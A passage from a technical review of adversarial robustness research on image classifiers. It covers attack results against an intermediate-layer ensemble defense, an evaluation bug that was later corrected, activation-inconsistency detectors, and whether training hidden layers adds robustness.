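| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The intermediate layers had stayed correct because nobody had attacked them. When an attack targeted all of them at once, a change of 8/255 was usually enough to fool the combination.

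Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger networks or those with adversarial training, because these were not public. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of their report that allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected attack. To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

Jabary (2025) later tried a similar design in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, combining classifiers on intermediate ResNet layers with noise during training. The approach showed some promise, but he also concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was unattainable without adversarial training.

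Disagreement between layers might still help detect attacked images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes two tests for inconsistencies in a network's activations, one for the intermediate layers and one for the final scores. Like the detector in *The Odds are Odd*, these tests need to be evaluated against an adaptive attack, here one that tries to keep the layers consistent.

### Whether later layers need their own protection

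The later layers seem to need little extra protection against an attacker who stays within the pixel limit. Networks trained against pixel attacks are fragile when someone edits their activations directly, but attacks that try to exploit this weakness through pixel changes lower accuracy by only a fraction of a point more than AutoAttack does. Fine-tuning on hidden-layer perturbations improved robustness by more than that, but better pixel training has matched the improvement.

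The case for training the hidden layers directly is stronger when attackers can change shapes, objects or scenes, but it rests mainly on one image experiment with a weak baseline. The 18 attacks in that experiment were mostly effects such as fog and snow, not changes to what the picture shows. The most useful layer to train was the last one in the ImageNet experiment, an early one in the language models and in fast training, and one partway through in the work of Kumari and colleagues, so the results don't favor later layers in general.

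A better test would start with two copies of a well-trained robust network and train one of them further on perturbations to its hidden layers. An image generator could then change an object's shape or background until each copy made a mistake. If the copy with hidden-layer training needed clearly larger changes, that would show that pixel training had left a gap in robustness. The experimenters would also need to compare the activations these images produce with the perturbed activations used in training, to check whether the perturbations resembled changes that an image can cause.
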